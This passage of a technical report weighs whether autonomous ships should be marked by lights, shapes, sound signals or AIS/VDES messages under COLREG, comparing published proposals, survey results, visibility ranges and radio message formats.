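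However, COLREG already has lights that identify a vessel without giving it priority. A pilot vessel shows white over red but has no special right of way, and neither does a hovercraft, which shows a flashing yellow light. Wing-in-ground craft flash a red light and must keep clear of all other vessels. A new light for autonomous ships could work the same way, given the Code's statement that they have no privilege. The risk of misunderstanding would be greatest in the first few years, before most mariners had learned what the light meant.

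A special signal might also lead people to take advantage of a ship they knew to be cautious. A stand-on vessel must act as a last resort, and well-made software will do so every time. The skipper of a fishing boat that ought to give way could save a few minutes by holding course and relying on the machine to turn. That would be riskier with an unknown officer on the other bridge. Surveys and sea trials have begun to show whether mariners behave this way. Omitting the signal would probably give only partial protection, since people who work the same waters every day would soon learn which ships always yield.

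A signal could also invite boarding or theft if it told thieves that nobody was aboard to resist them or raise the alarm. This is a strong objection to a signal that means "no crew", but a weaker one to a signal that means "software is steering". Porathe uses "autonomous mode" for any ship that a program is navigating, even if an officer is standing by on the bridge, so a light with that meaning would not show whether the ship was empty. A small survey boat with no cabin is obviously crewless with or without a signal. Radio is arguably the greater worry, since a message saying that a ship had no crew would reach everyone in range with a receiver.

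The last objection is that more lights make the existing ones harder to read. An officer looking at the starboard side of a large survey ship at night may already see six: two white masthead lights, a green sidelight, and red, white and red in a vertical line. COLREG already restricts additional signals. In the text published by the U.S. Coast Guard, Rule 1 lets governments create them for warships and fishing fleets, but as far as possible they must be impossible to mistake for any other authorised signal.

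A new light would cause difficulty for software as well as people. DNV expects autonomous ships to recognise all the lights and shapes in COLREG, and developers would have to update every such system to recognise any new light. Margat and Stadermann explain that a camera on a rolling ship may register one lamp as several, and that it must record a flashing light for some time before software can interpret the rhythm. These problems weigh most against a flashing signal or one in a colour close to red, green, white or yellow, and much less against a radio message.

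### Making the manoeuvre the signal

People who want no special signal argue that an autonomous ship can show what it is doing by turning early and far enough for the other ship to see, as Rule 8 already requires. Larsen, Heiberg and colleagues (2021), in *Risk-based implementation of COLREGs for autonomous surface vehicles using deep reinforcement learning*, describe the sharp turns that COLREG requires as a form of communication between ships. They add that these turns are often not the best way to save energy, or even to reduce the risk of collision.

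An example shows how much difference the size of a turn makes. Two ships are four miles apart on a clear night, each making 12 knots. The autonomous ship is heading due north. The other ship, with an officer on watch, is 20 degrees off the autonomous ship's starboard bow and heading south-west, on a course of 220 degrees. The bearing between them is constant and they will collide in about ten and a half minutes. The autonomous ship has to give way. It could turn 30 degrees to starboard at once, or make six turns of 5 degrees, one minute apart. (The figures below ignore the time a ship takes to swing round.)

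The officer sees two white masthead lights, the lower one to the right. If they are 100 metres apart along the ship, the gap between them looks about half as wide as a full moon. After a 30-degree turn, the lower light is to the left of the higher one, and the sidelight, once it is close enough to see, is red instead of green. The officer now sees the ship's port side and can have little doubt that the ship has turned.

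After a 5-degree turn, the gap between the white lights is about a quarter narrower and the sidelight is still green. A ship yawing a few degrees in a swell would look much the same. The lower white light does not cross to the other side of the upper one until the fourth small turn, three minutes after the first.

On radar, the officer has to judge from the ship's track and bearing:

| Minutes since first turn | Distance off old track, one 30° turn | Distance off old track, six 5° turns | Change in bearing, one 30° turn | Change in bearing, six 5° turns |
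|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 185 m | 30 m | 1.6° | 0.3° |
| 2 | 370 m | 95 m | 3.7° | 0.9° |
| 3 | 555 m | 190 m | 6.2° | 2.0° |

A radar beam one degree wide smears an echo across about 130 metres at a range of four miles. A sideways move of 30 metres is well within that smear, but a move of 185 metres is clearly outside it. Automatic tracking radars average echoes over several sweeps to reduce this kind of error, which makes them slow to show a small change of course. If a ship makes a new turn every minute, the course shown on the screen is always somewhat out of date.

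Both manoeuvres prevent the collision, with the ships passing about a mile apart after the single turn and about 0.8 miles apart after the six small ones. A program that compared only passing distances might rate them almost equally. But with the small turns, nearly a third of the available time goes by before the officer has good evidence that the autonomous ship is giving way. By then the officer may have decided that it is not, and started a turn that the software had not predicted.

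Porathe recounts a collision in the English Channel in the 1970s. The pilot of a bulk carrier recognised the ferry St. Germain on radar and assumed that it would cross ahead on its usual route to Dover. He gave way with a series of small turns to starboard, but the ferry was turning slowly to port to look for a clearer place to cross the traffic lanes. The ships collided and passengers died. People were in charge of both ships, so a signal for control state would not have helped either of them, whereas the pilot could have used information about the ferry's intended route.

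A 2015 collision off Cape Kodomari, Japan, was similar. According to *Active Learning-augmented Intention-aware Obstacle Avoidance of Autonomous Surface Vehicles in High-traffic Waters* (2024), the give-way vessel took no avoiding action, and those on the other vessel wrongly thought it would pass ahead. The two accidents weaken the case for a mode signal. They also pose a problem for relying on manoeuvres alone, because a manoeuvre shows an intention only after a ship has begun to act on it.

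Ships also need room to signal their intentions by manoeuvring. Rule 8 requires a readily apparent change only "if the circumstances of the case admit". A 30-degree turn could put a ship aground in a narrow channel or bring it too close to a third vessel in crowded water. The alternative is often to slow down, but this is difficult to see at night because the ship's lights keep the same arrangement.

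### How developers build this into software

Developers have been slow to consider whether other ships can see an autonomous ship's turn. Larsen and colleagues trained a simulated ship by reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error to earn a numerical reward. They focused on Rules 14 to 16, which cover head-on and crossing encounters and the give-way vessel's duty, because they found Rules 6 and 8, on safe speed and avoiding action, particularly hard to express in numbers. This left out Rule 8's requirement that a turn be visible to other ships.

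Waltz and Okhrin (2022), in *Spatial-temporal recurrent reinforcement learning for autonomous ships*, note that a common older method can make a ship's course oscillate. The method excludes every combination of speed and direction that would lead to a collision and chooses from the rest, but its choice can switch back and forth as the other ship moves. The resulting course resembles the succession of small alterations that ships should avoid under Rule 8. Waltz and Okhrin instead trained a program to steer a simulated 320-metre tanker, with COLREG built into its reward. They tested it on several problems, including a standard set of 18 encounters with several ships, and reported that it obeyed the rules and steered realistically.

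More recent work makes a noticeable turn an explicit requirement. *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning* (2025) uses formal versions of the rules to look for encounters in which the software breaks them. Under these formal rules, a give-way ship has to change course detectably within a set time, so that the risk of collision is over within twice that time. *Auditable and Deployable Multi-Agent Motion Planning via Posetal Games from Legal Guidelines* (2026) likewise calls for give-way vessels to alter course observably. Following Rule 2, it puts avoiding a collision above strict compliance with the rules for each type of encounter. *Staying on Spec* (2026) describes a monitor that checks an autonomous vessel's behaviour against the rules in real time, allowing for the range of positions the other vessel might reach.

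A formula can check that a ship has turned by a given angle within a given time, but not whether an officer on another bridge would notice the turn. To find that out, developers would have to show people the manoeuvres and ask them what they saw. A review, *Navigational Safety of Marine Surface Vehicles in Restricted Visibility* (2026), lists interpreting COLREG and translating it into algorithms as continuing challenges.

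A ship that obeys the rules can also collide with one that breaks them. *Intelligent Sailing Model for Open Sea Navigation* (2025) reports a test of a rule-following model in 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios. The model complied with the rules 96% of the time as a container ship and 92% as a tanker, but 3–4% of the scenarios ended in a collision. Those collisions happened when the other vessel did not react as the rules require. The simulations cannot show how often real ships would behave that way.

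### Unwritten practice and the unanswered call

Rule 2 and several other COLREG rules depend on an unwritten standard, "the ordinary practice of seamen", also known as good seamanship. Margat and Stadermann found no single accepted definition of it. Under one they quote, the standard is that of an average good master and crew, and extraordinary skill isn't required. *Resolving Legal Ambiguities* (2025) describes a two-level test in which an autonomous vessel has to satisfy a checklist of rules and also show the tacit judgement expected on a well-run ship. According to Margat and Stadermann, when classification societies mention good seamanship in their guidance on autonomous ships, they apply it to crews and remote operators. This doesn't settle what good seamanship means for a program that steers without them.

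Some of this practice contradicts the written rules. An officer on the Stena Carisma, a ferry that ran between Sweden and Denmark at over 30 knots, told Porathe that they always "keep out of the way of everything that moves", because the ferry was so fast and manoeuvrable. Ferries between Helsingborg and Helsingør also usually keep clear, regardless of COLREG. Other mariners on these routes presumably come to expect this. If an operator replaced one of the ferries with an autonomous one that followed COLREG strictly, it would hold its course in encounters where they expected it to yield.

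This is probably the most serious problem for the argument from equal duties. The behaviour would have changed even though the duties had not, and a mark would warn other mariners not to rely on the local custom. As another remedy, Porathe suggests using records of ships' movements to work out what "early" and "substantial" mean in each area. He also wants the software to behave like a human. A program that looked several hours ahead might turn to avoid a situation that nearby officers had not yet foreseen, and they would not understand the turn.

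Seafarers do not all act alike either. *Challenges and Solutions to COLREGs on MASS Ethical Issues in Vessel Manoeuvring* (He, 2024) reports what a small group of masters, mates, pilots, lawyers and officials said they would do if small boats blocked a large ship in a narrow channel. One answer from tanker masters was that, in an extreme case, the master of a loaded supertanker would ram a vessel in the way, since running aground could spill its oil. Almost all the second and third mates preferred to run aground. Ships carry no light to show which choice the person on the bridge would make, and mariners manage without one.

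Officers manage partly by talking to other ships. He points out that many small boats in coastal waters ignore or don't understand COLREG, and may stop or turn without warning. An officer who has to depart from the rules to avoid one needs to act quickly and tell other large ships nearby. Officers also use VHF radio to clear up what lights and radar leave uncertain. Most autonomous navigation systems cannot yet interpret sound signals or VHF calls, and the MASS Code does not specifically require them to, according to The Maritime Executive's *IMO Passes Non-Mandatory Safety Code for Autonomous Ships*.

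Rule 5 requires a look-out "by sight and hearing", so an opponent of marking can argue that the owner of a ship that cannot hear should fix it or keep it in port. This is legally correct, and the Code does expect remote operators to be able to monitor the radio and reply. But an operator may be looking after several ships, and the data link may fail. An officer who calls a ship two miles away and hears nothing may spend a minute calling again before deciding to turn. Knowing beforehand that nobody would answer would have saved that minute. A light for autonomous operation would be only a rough guide to whether anyone will answer, since a ship steered by software may have an attentive operator ashore, and a crewed ship may have an officer who is too busy to pick up the handset.

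## The case for a light, shape or sound that marks autonomous operation

The main argument for a visible or audible mark is that it reaches everyone on the water, whatever equipment they carry. An officer who calls a ship on VHF and gets no reply can still use radar and AIS, but a person in a kayak or rowing boat usually has neither and may have no radio.

Porathe describes a place where such a signal would matter, the narrow inshore waters around Porsgrunn and Larvik in southern Norway. The builders of Yara Birkeland, an 80-metre electric container ship designed to sail without a crew, planned to test it there. Gas carriers share the channels with kayaks and, in summer, many small pleasure boats. In 2015 the area's traffic centre asked ships to alter their planned routes 623 times. The centre can warn vessels that have a radio, but kayakers have to rely on what they can see and hear.

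COLREG also lets the smallest boats rely on a human watchkeeper noticing them. Under Rule 25, as given in Knowledge of Sea's *Rule of the Road (COLREG)*, a rowing boat may go without fixed lights at night if it has a torch or lantern ready to show in time to prevent a collision. If software is keeping the look-out, the rower does not know whether its cameras will detect a hand-held light, and would do better to row clear early than to depend on the torch.

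A mode signal could give people in small boats a reason to act differently, even though the legal duties stay the same. They often depend on catching another person's eye, and they would know from a signal not to count on it. The argument is weaker for the officer of a large ship, who has other ways of being seen.

### What people have proposed

Porathe's proposal is the most specific. A ship would show a purple all-round light at the masthead at night whenever a computer program was navigating, even with an officer standing by on the bridge. He chose purple because ships do not use it for anything else, and notes that the car industry was debating the same colour. He does not specify a flash pattern or a day shape. He would also add a letter "A" to the ship's AIS symbol, which only people with a suitable display would see. The light would remind other mariners that the software may interpret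 the rules differently from a person, but it would create no new duty.

MarineLink's *Autonomous Cargo Ships and New Collision Regulations* (2022) calls for amending COLREG to create special lights, shapes and sound signals for autonomous operation, together with a new AIS designation. The article describes this as the simplest and most direct solution but does not specify the light's colour, its position or the whistle signal.

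Alongside the signals, it proposes a new COLREG annex on the technical requirements for autonomous systems. The annex would set the distances at which a system must detect other vessels and stand off from them, and the points at which it must decide on an avoiding manoeuvre. This would make the mark more useful, because programs from different makers may handle the same crossing differently. If every marked ship had to start its turn by a published distance, an officer who saw the light would know when to be concerned that the ship had not turned.

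Many seafarers want autonomous ships to be marked. In *Rules Required for Operating Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, Miyoshi, Fujimoto and colleagues (2022) asked 130 pilots, captains and navigation officers how ships should identify themselves as autonomous. Specified lights or shapes were chosen by 68.5%, and a signal by AIS or similar means by 96.2%. Nearly all the respondents work on ships with electronic displays, so the survey probably understates the value of a light to people without them.

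### American practice

The US Navigation Safety Advisory Council took a very different approach in 2011, proposing to class uncrewed autonomous craft as restricted in their ability to manoeuvre. This would have given them the existing lights and shapes for that status, along with its priority. According to *The Seabots are Coming Here* (Allen, 2012), the council also wanted to insert the word "manned" into the look-out rule so that it no longer applied to uncrewed craft. Other ships would then have had to avoid craft that had no duty to look out for them.

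The council moved away from this over the next four years. Detweiler and LeBouvier (2015) give a chronology. In December 2013 the council called for Coast Guard guidance, including recommendations on visual and electronic identification. In June 2014 it did not discuss uncrewed craft in detail, but acknowledged that it needed to discuss the boundaries between categories of them. It also thought that publishing best practices might be a good step, even though they would not be legally enforceable. In February 2015, after reviewing a Coast Guard draft, it recommended no change to COLREG and took no position on whether uncrewed craft are vessels. It said that those that are not vessels would operate at their own risk, and that industry should equip them with appropriate lighting, sounds and electronic means of preventing collisions.

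The U.S. Coast Guard then put the subject on the council's agenda as Task 15-01, "Unmanned Maritime Systems Best Practices", which is also the title of the council's Resolution 16-01. Maritime Safety Innovation Lab's *Unmanned Maritime Systems (UMS)*, a page of links on the subject, contrasts the resolution's caution with Rolls-Royce's plans for crewless ships. As best practice, the resolution was not binding on operators, and the crews of other vessels could not learn from it what a light meant.

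COLREG requires lights only of vessels, so whether a craft counts as a vessel affects how it must be marked. In the United States, that can depend on the craft's purpose, design and operating characteristics, according to the National Academies' *Leveraging Unmanned Systems for Coast Guard Missions* (2020). The threshold is not high, since the Coast Guard decided in 2008 that a paddleboard is a vessel under American law. But if a small floating robot falls below it, the only marks it carries may be voluntary.

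NOAA (2025), the American ocean and weather agency, lists such marks in a manual for its own uncrewed craft. Those that work mainly at the surface should carry the following, so far as is practicable and appropriate:

- a marking such as the word "UNCREWED";
- the owner's name, contact details and an identification number;
- a high-visibility colour, radar reflectors and other reflective markings;
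- an AIS transponder that broadcasts a unique identifier, for example "UNCREWED";
- devices that make and listen for the sound signals in COLREG.

The manual calls for appropriate lights but does not define a special one. The painted word shows that nobody is aboard, but not whether a program or a remote operator is steering. The manual does not apply to companies that run their own craft and sell the data to NOAA.

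For other operators, the U.S. Coast Guard's *Oversight of Unmanned, Autonomous and Remote-Control Operations* (2026) lists topics that a captain of the port, the official responsible for safety in a port area, may want to discuss before an uncrewed craft sails. They include the craft's identifying markings, its control modes and how it will comply with COLREG, especially on look-out, manoeuvrability and lighting. The guidance is not binding and prescribes no light or marking. The captain of the port can broadcast a notice to mariners or close an area temporarily, but neither measure protects a kayaker who has not heard about it.

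American inland law provides a light that marks an unusual vessel but explicitly gives it no special privilege. Vessels doing government-sanctioned public safety work, and commercial vessels doing similar work, may show an alternately flashing red and yellow light, placed where it does not interfere with their navigation lights.

Some hydrographers recommend running this light day and night on uncrewed survey boats, at sea as well as on inland waters, and painting the boats bright yellow, orange or red. They have found it safer when other mariners can see that the boat is unusual. But the light already has a meaning, so an American boater may mistake the craft for a rescue boat and approach it for help. A foreign officer at sea would also have no rule that explains the light.

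The proposals and practices differ mainly in what they ask other people to do:

| Proposal or practice | Light | By day | What others should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Porathe | Purple, all-round, at the masthead; no rhythm given | "A" on the AIS symbol; no shape | Allow for software's reading of the rules |
| MarineLink | New light, not described | New shape, not described | Recognise autonomous operation |
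| Advisory council, 2011 | Red, white, red in a vertical line, steady | Ball, diamond, ball | Keep out of the way |
| NOAA | No special light | "UNCREWED" and a bright colour | Detect, identify and avoid the craft |
| Some survey boats | Red and yellow, flashing alternately, clear of the navigation lights | The same light and bright paint | Take extra care; the boat has no priority |

### Colours, masts and waves

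A new light has to look different from all the others. COLREG already uses white, red, green and yellow lights, including flashing red and yellow ones. Its flashing lights flash at least 120 times a minute. Slower rhythms are mostly used by buoys, such as the preferred-channel marks that Margat and Stadermann cite, which flash red or green in groups of two and then one. Police boats in the United States and elsewhere use blue, so purple is one of the few colours left.

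Purple is hard to recognise at a distance. It is a mixture of red and blue, and the centre of the human retina has almost no receptors for blue. A distant purple lamp may therefore look red, the colour used for port sidelights and in some warning signals. Developers would have to test this with observers at sea before fitting such a light to ships. Some leisure sailors are also colour-blind, and unlike professional officers, they do not have to pass a colour vision test.

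Making a light bright enough to see at night is fairly easy. A lamp needs about 12 candelas to be visible at three miles, by the COLREGs formula. Annex I requires full intensity from five degrees above the horizontal to five degrees below it. Filling that band all the way round takes about 13 lumens, less than a fiftieth of the output of an ordinary household bulb. Battery power used to be a bigger obstacle. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Lights for Unmanned Barges* (1989) allowed battery lights on barges although none then available could reasonably meet the vertical requirement. Modern LEDs make that requirement much easier to meet on battery power.

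But if a small boat rolls 20 degrees each way, the bright band of its light repeatedly swings away from an observer off its side, and a steady light seems to blink. The rolling would also interrupt a slow flashing code. A lamp a metre above the water also disappears behind any sizeable wave.

A lamp is nearly useless as a long-range mark by day. An observer in daylight needs roughly a thousandth of a lux to notice a light, about 5,000 times the night threshold. By the same formula, the 12-candela lamp would be visible for only about 110 metres. To reach three miles, it would need some 60,000 candelas in every direction, the output of about eighty household bulbs. A ship could power such a lamp, but a small solar-powered survey boat could not.

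Signals made of several lights need a tall mast. Annex I requires ships of 20 metres or more to space such lights at least two metres apart, with the lowest at least four metres above the hull. Shorter vessels must space them at least one metre apart, with the lowest at least two metres above the gunwale, the top edge of the hull, so a column of three reaches at least four metres above the gunwale. NOAA's smallest class of surface craft is less than three metres long, so the mast would be taller than the boat is long.

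The lights can't be mounted much closer together without becoming hard to tell apart. A normal eye can separate two points about one arcminute apart, or a sixtieth of a degree. Lights two metres apart are separated by slightly more than that angle when seen from three miles, and lights one metre apart by slightly less when seen from two miles, so the spacing in the rule is about what the eye needs at the required range. Lights 30 centimetres apart on a short mast would merge into one beyond about half a mile. For small craft, a single lamp with its own colour or rhythm is a better design than another column.

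Large ships also have trouble fitting lights. The U.S. Navy (2017) exempted one ship from several requirements, including those on the arc of visibility of its middle task lights and the distance between its masthead lights. Another notice, the U.S. Navy's *Certifications and Exemptions under the International Regulations for Preventing Collisions at Sea*, concerns the vertical spacing of a ship's restricted-manoeuvring lights. If warships with tall masts can't always fit the present lights as the rules require, an extra one won't be simple to place. Under Annex I, masts and other structures may block an all-round light only in arcs of six degrees or less, and the best position is usually already occupied.

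Day shapes are less practical than lights. A standard ball is 0.6 metres across, and shapes in a column hang at least 1.5 metres apart, so a ball, a diamond and a ball take up about 5.4 metres. Vessels under 20 metres may use smaller shapes, closer together, which are harder to see. A shape for autonomous operation would also have to come down whenever a person took over the steering, and on a ship with no one aboard a machine would have to lower it. Porathe's "A" could not simply move from the radar screen to the mast, because small boats with divers in the water already show a rigid copy of signal flag "A".

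A sound signal would help most in fog, where someone without radar has nothing else to rely on. None of the proposals includes a sound pattern. In fog, one prolonged blast, two prolonged, one prolonged followed by two or three short, and four short already have meanings, and listeners have to count the blasts over engine noise. The vessel would also have to sound the ordinary fog signal as well as the new one, since other ships still need to know whether it is moving.

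### How much warning a mark gives

A mark gives warning time equal to the distance at which someone can recognise it, divided by the vessels' closing speed. Two ships meeting head-on at 15 knots each close at 30 knots, so a light visible at three miles gives six minutes' warning and a mark visible at one mile gives two.

The light and whistle ranges in the table are the COLREG minimum or nominal figures. The ranges for shapes and lettering follow from the limits of normal eyesight without binoculars.

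| Signal | Range, nautical miles | Warning at 15 knots | Warning at 30 knots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masthead light, ship of 50 m or more | 6 | 24 min | 12 min |
| Coloured all-round light, ship of 50 m or more | 3 | 12 min | 6 min |
| Coloured all-round light, shorter vessel | 2 | 8 min | 4 min |
| Whistle, ship of 200 m or more | 2 | 8 min | 4 min |
| Ball 0.6 m across, visible only as a dot | 1 | 4 min | 2 min |
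| Whistle, vessel under 20 m | 0.5 | 2 min | 1 min |
| Painted letters 30 cm high | 0.1 | 27 s | 13 s |

The officer needs much of the six minutes to notice the light, remember what it means, watch the bearing for a minute or two and decide what to do, and a large ship then takes time to respond to its rudder. Porathe quotes a Nautical Institute guideline that ships should try to pass at least two miles apart in the open sea and one mile apart in restricted waters. Two ships on a collision course three miles apart can pass two miles apart only if one immediately changes its track relative to the other by about 42 degrees. From six miles, about 20 degrees is enough.

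Miyoshi and colleagues suggest that other ships should be able to tell that a vessel is autonomous from six miles away. They base this partly on the range of masthead lights, and several of their respondents gave six miles as the distance for acting "in ample time". Others said eight or twelve, and none said two or less. A merchant ship could easily power a coloured lamp that reached six miles, but mariners would also have to be able to recognise its colour at that distance, whether purple or another colour the states chose.

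The figures are much better for a kayaker, who at three knots covers about 185 metres in two minutes, several times the width of the largest ship. A mark that an officer sees too late to plan a wide passing distance can therefore still give someone in a small, nimble boat time to get clear, and these people have the least access to other information. The painted word becomes readable too late to help almost anyone under way. It is more useful to the crew of a harbour launch alongside, or to a fisherman who finds the craft adrift and wants to know whom to telephone.

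### What ships may show today

An owner could probably fit a purple light now, within the limits that Rule 20 sets on extra lights at night. If purple does look red at two miles, people could mistake it for a prescribed light, and the rule would forbid it. The rule sets no such limit by day, and COLREG doesn't restrict the colour of a hull or the words on it.

Rule 36 lets any vessel make light or sound signals to attract another's attention "if necessary", provided that nobody can mistake them for other authorised signals. An autonomous ship could use it to flash a lamp at a yacht that had not reacted. The rule is a poor basis for a light that stays on all night, because a permanent signal identifies the ship rather than responding to a particular need. Its warning against strobes also counts against the brightest flashing designs.

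Neither rule gives an extra light a meaning. A port or national authority can assign one on its inland waters under Rule 1(b), as the United States has done with the red and yellow light. A harbour could require every autonomous ferry to show a particular lamp, print a picture of it in the local sailing guide and put up posters at marinas and kayak clubs. People who use the same waters every week would learn it quickly, but an officer on a visiting ship might not, and the lamp would have no meaning outside the harbour limits.

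Rule 1(c) of COLREG lets a state create additional lights, shapes and whistle signals for its warships, at sea as well as in port. American submarines, for example, may show an amber light that flashes once a second for three seconds and then stays dark for three. A navy could give its uncrewed warships a similar light without waiting for the IMO. Because navies operate many of the larger uncrewed craft, this may be the quickest way to test a distinctive light at sea. A worldwide signal for merchant ships would still require an amendment to COLREG.

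### Borrowing another vessel's lights

An operator may be tempted to take a shortcut and use lights that every trained officer already knows, either two reds for "not under command" or red, white and red for "restricted in ability to manoeuvre". The argument for this is that an uncrewed craft has nobody in command on board, or that its limited awareness restricts what it can safely do. Showing these lights also seems prudent, since other ships will keep clear.

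A survey boat may be correct to show the red, white and red lights. COLREG lists surveying among the kinds of work that can restrict a vessel's ability to manoeuvre, and a boat towing a sonar along a fixed line may be unable to turn away. Boats under 12 metres may show these lights but don't have to. The survey work justifies the lights whether or not a crew is aboard, so the boat should switch them off when it finishes surveying and heads home.

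Allen argues that the lack of a crew does not justify relieving a vessel of the duty to keep a look-out or giving it priority over other ships. He imagines two craft with the same design, sensors and collision-avoidance program, doing the same work, but only one carries a person to monitor the system. Since both can manoeuvre equally well, he asks why COLREG should treat the uncrewed one differently. He also points out that some naval craft are designed to avoid detection, so other ships would struggle to keep out of their way.

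Most seafarers surveyed by Miyoshi and colleagues would not give autonomous ships an existing special status either, and 81.5% would class them as ordinary power-driven vessels. Only 12.3% chose "restricted in her ability to manoeuvre" and 4.6% "not under command". For remotely controlled ships, these two figures were slightly higher, at 13.8% and 9.2%.

The two red lights would also make a ship harder to see. Knowledge of Sea's text of Rule 27 has a vessel not under command that is making way show sidelights and a sternlight with its two red lights, but does not list masthead lights. A container ship using this signal would therefore replace white lights visible at six miles with red ones that need to be visible only at three. At a closing speed of 30 knots, an officer on an approaching ship would have six minutes' warning instead of twelve.

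The lights would also give that officer false information. They mean that the ship cannot keep out of the way, so an officer who sees them will plan a turn around the ship, expecting it to do nothing. If the software is working, it may detect the risk and turn too, perhaps into the water the officer has just chosen. If the steering then really fails, the ship has no way to show it, because the breakdown lights have been on since it left port.

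The signal for restricted ability to manoeuvre causes a different problem near deep-draught ships. Rule 18 tells most vessels to avoid impeding a ship constrained by its draught, but exempts those restricted in their ability to manoeuvre. A ten-metre robot vessel that claimed this status without cause could oblige a loaded tanker to keep clear of it where the tanker has almost no room to turn. In a narrow channel the claim may not help the robot vessel, since Rule 9 forbids vessels under 20 metres to impede ships that can navigate safely only within the channel.

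Hydrographers with experience of uncrewed survey boats advise against both signals for a more practical reason. Other mariners tend to ignore the signals, and operators come to rely on protection the signals don't provide. The hydrographers instead recommend treating the boat as the give-way vessel in every crossing. That is sensible for a small craft that can stop within a few lengths, but it has to give way early. Once there is a risk of collision and the other ship must keep clear, Rule 17 requires the survey boat to hold its course and speed, and a late turn could spoil an avoiding manoeuvre the other ship has already begun.

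## The case for announcing mode and intentions by radio

A lamp can show that software is steering a ship, but a radio message can also include the ship's plan to turn south in nine minutes and a way to reach the person supervising it. Supporters of radio announcements want autonomous ships to broadcast some combination of their control state, operating limits, intended route and a contact for the remote operator.

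Radio also reaches further than lights. Two large ships can usually receive each other's VHF signals from about 20 miles away, even in fog, whereas a coloured light is only required to be visible from three miles. If the ships are closing at 30 knots, radio gives 40 minutes' warning instead of six. Radio was also more popular than lights or shapes among the seafarers Miyoshi and colleagues surveyed. Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares (2025) reviewed 100 studies in *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* and also favour sharing standardised data, including routes and intentions, over VDES. Their review is mainly about what operators ashore need to see on their screens.

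### What AIS already sends

SOLAS requires AIS on ships of 300 gross tonnage or more on international voyages, cargo ships of 500 or more on domestic voyages, and passenger ships of any size. These ships must keep it on at all times, except where international rules protect navigational information. Every cargo ship covered by the MASS Code therefore already has a transmitter, so a mode message would need new software but no extra space on the mast.

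An AIS set takes the ship's position and speed from a satellite receiver, usually GPS, and its heading from a compass. The system divides each minute into 2,250 time slots on each of two channels so that ships don't transmit over one another. Each large ship's set transmits in a free slot and includes in its message the slot it will use next.

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency that coordinates the use of radio, sets the technical standard in *Technical characteristics for VHF automatic identification system using time division multiple access* (2026). Under this standard, a large ship's set reports every ten seconds at up to 14 knots, every six seconds at up to 23 knots and every two seconds above that. Below 23 knots, it reports more often while the ship is turning. It sends the ship's name, type, dimensions and voyage details every six minutes, or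 when someone changes them.

The obvious field for reporting control state is the navigational status, which has 16 possible values. The crew normally select one from a fixed list, and nearly all sets now at sea use the list in the standard's 2014 edition. That list includes under way using engine, at anchor, not under command, restricted in ability to manoeuvre, moored, aground and fishing, but it has no value for autonomous or remote operation.

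The ITU once gave the IMO a chance to add an AIS navigational status for autonomous ships. In a letter attached to IMO's *Revision of Recommendation ITU-R M.1371-5* (2018), an ITU working party pointed out that status values 9, 10 and 13 were only reserved, and asked whether the IMO still needed them and how best to use them. The working party mentioned a request to set aside 13 for regional use, but none concerning autonomous ships.

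Porathe, MarineLink and NOAA have suggested AIS markings, but none of these is a navigational status value. NOAA's example, "UNCREWED", could instead go in the 20-character field for a ship's name.

A status value would in any case be an awkward way to signal autonomy, because a ship can send only one at a time. If 13 meant "autonomous", a ship whose rudder jammed while software was steering would have to stop sending 13 to send "not under command", and a survey ship under software control would have to choose between "autonomous" and "restricted". Control state can coincide with almost any other status, so it needs its own field.

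The 2014 message format had room for a field showing who or what is steering. The message tables in ITU (2023), which follow that format, include three unused bits in a large ship's position report. Three bits allow eight values, enough for "not available", "crew on board", "remote operator", "software" and a few combinations. The same report already has a small field for declaring a manoeuvre, which a vessel on an inland waterway can use to show that it is engaged in a special passing arrangement. Older receivers would ignore a new field until their owners updated them, but would still read the rest of the message.

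Ship type is another candidate. The ITU assigns the numbers 1 to 99 to defined types and reserves 100 to 199 for regional use and 200 to 255 for future use. A coastal state might use a regional number to mark crewless craft in its own waters. That would suit a boat built without a cabin better than a ship whose crew hands control to software on leaving harbour, because a vessel's type is supposed to be permanent.

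AIS data include a flag that marks a station as "operating in autonomous and continuous mode". This is the default setting, and it means that the radio sets its own transmission times instead of following a schedule from a shore station. Crewed ships can also have this flag, so it can't be used to identify autonomous ships.

### What small craft leave out

Yachts, workboats and small uncrewed craft that carry AIS generally use Class B sets, which are simpler than the Class A sets on large ships. One version of Class B (SO) books its slots in advance as Class A does, while the cheaper version (CS) listens for a quiet moment and then transmits. The table compares them for a vessel making 12 knots.

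| | Class A | Class B "SO" | Class B "CS" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time between position reports | 10 s | 30 s | 30 s |
| Distance covered in that time | 62 m | 185 m | 185 m |
| Time between reports while turning | 3⅓ s | 30 s | 30 s |
| Navigational status | Yes | No | No |
| Data messages, such as a route | Yes | Yes, up to three slots | No |
| Longest safety text to all stations | 90 characters, or 161 in reserved slots | 90 characters | 16 characters |

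The missing status field matters most for small survey boats. A ten-metre boat towing a sonar need not show the lights for "restricted in ability to manoeuvre", and if it uses Class B AIS, it cannot broadcast that status either. An officer on a nearby ship may therefore see only a small vessel that does not turn.

Safety messages, which are short free texts, are a makeshift solution. "NO CREW ON BOARD" is 16 characters, short enough for even the cheapest set to broadcast. A Class A set could add a working channel and a telephone number. But some Class B sets have no screen for safety messages, so the yacht crew that most needs the warning may not see it.

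A craft working from a parent ship can also identify that ship through its call sign. According to the U.S. Coast Guard Navigation Center's *AIS data by station*, the call sign should be the letter "A" followed by the last six digits of the parent ship's radio identity number. An officer who recognised the pattern would at least know which ship to call.

Class B position reports have eight spare bits, more than enough for a control-state field. If states ever define such a field, it should cover both Class A and Class B, since many of the uncrewed craft now at sea are small.

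### What VDES adds

The IMO's committee adopted the rules for VDES on 21 May 2026. From 1 January 2028, a ship may carry VDES instead of AIS, unless enough governments object by July 2027 to block the change. Carriage is voluntary, according to DNV's *IMO MSC 111* (2026), so shipowners can keep AIS.

VDES has four components: AIS, separate channels for short data messages, a faster ship-to-ship and ship-to-shore link, and a satellite link. The faster link can carry up to about 307 kilobits a second, 32 times the rate of AIS. A 1,000-byte route plan would take around 16 AIS messages of three slots each. The faster link, at its top rate, could send the same plan in less than a thirtieth of a second, not counting transmission overhead.

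The performance standards that IMO adopted with the rules give position reports and safety information priority over everything else, so a stream of route plans should not delay them. The equipment must be able to authenticate AIS messages and check digital signatures, which confirm who sent a message and that nobody has altered it. The standards do not define a message for control state.

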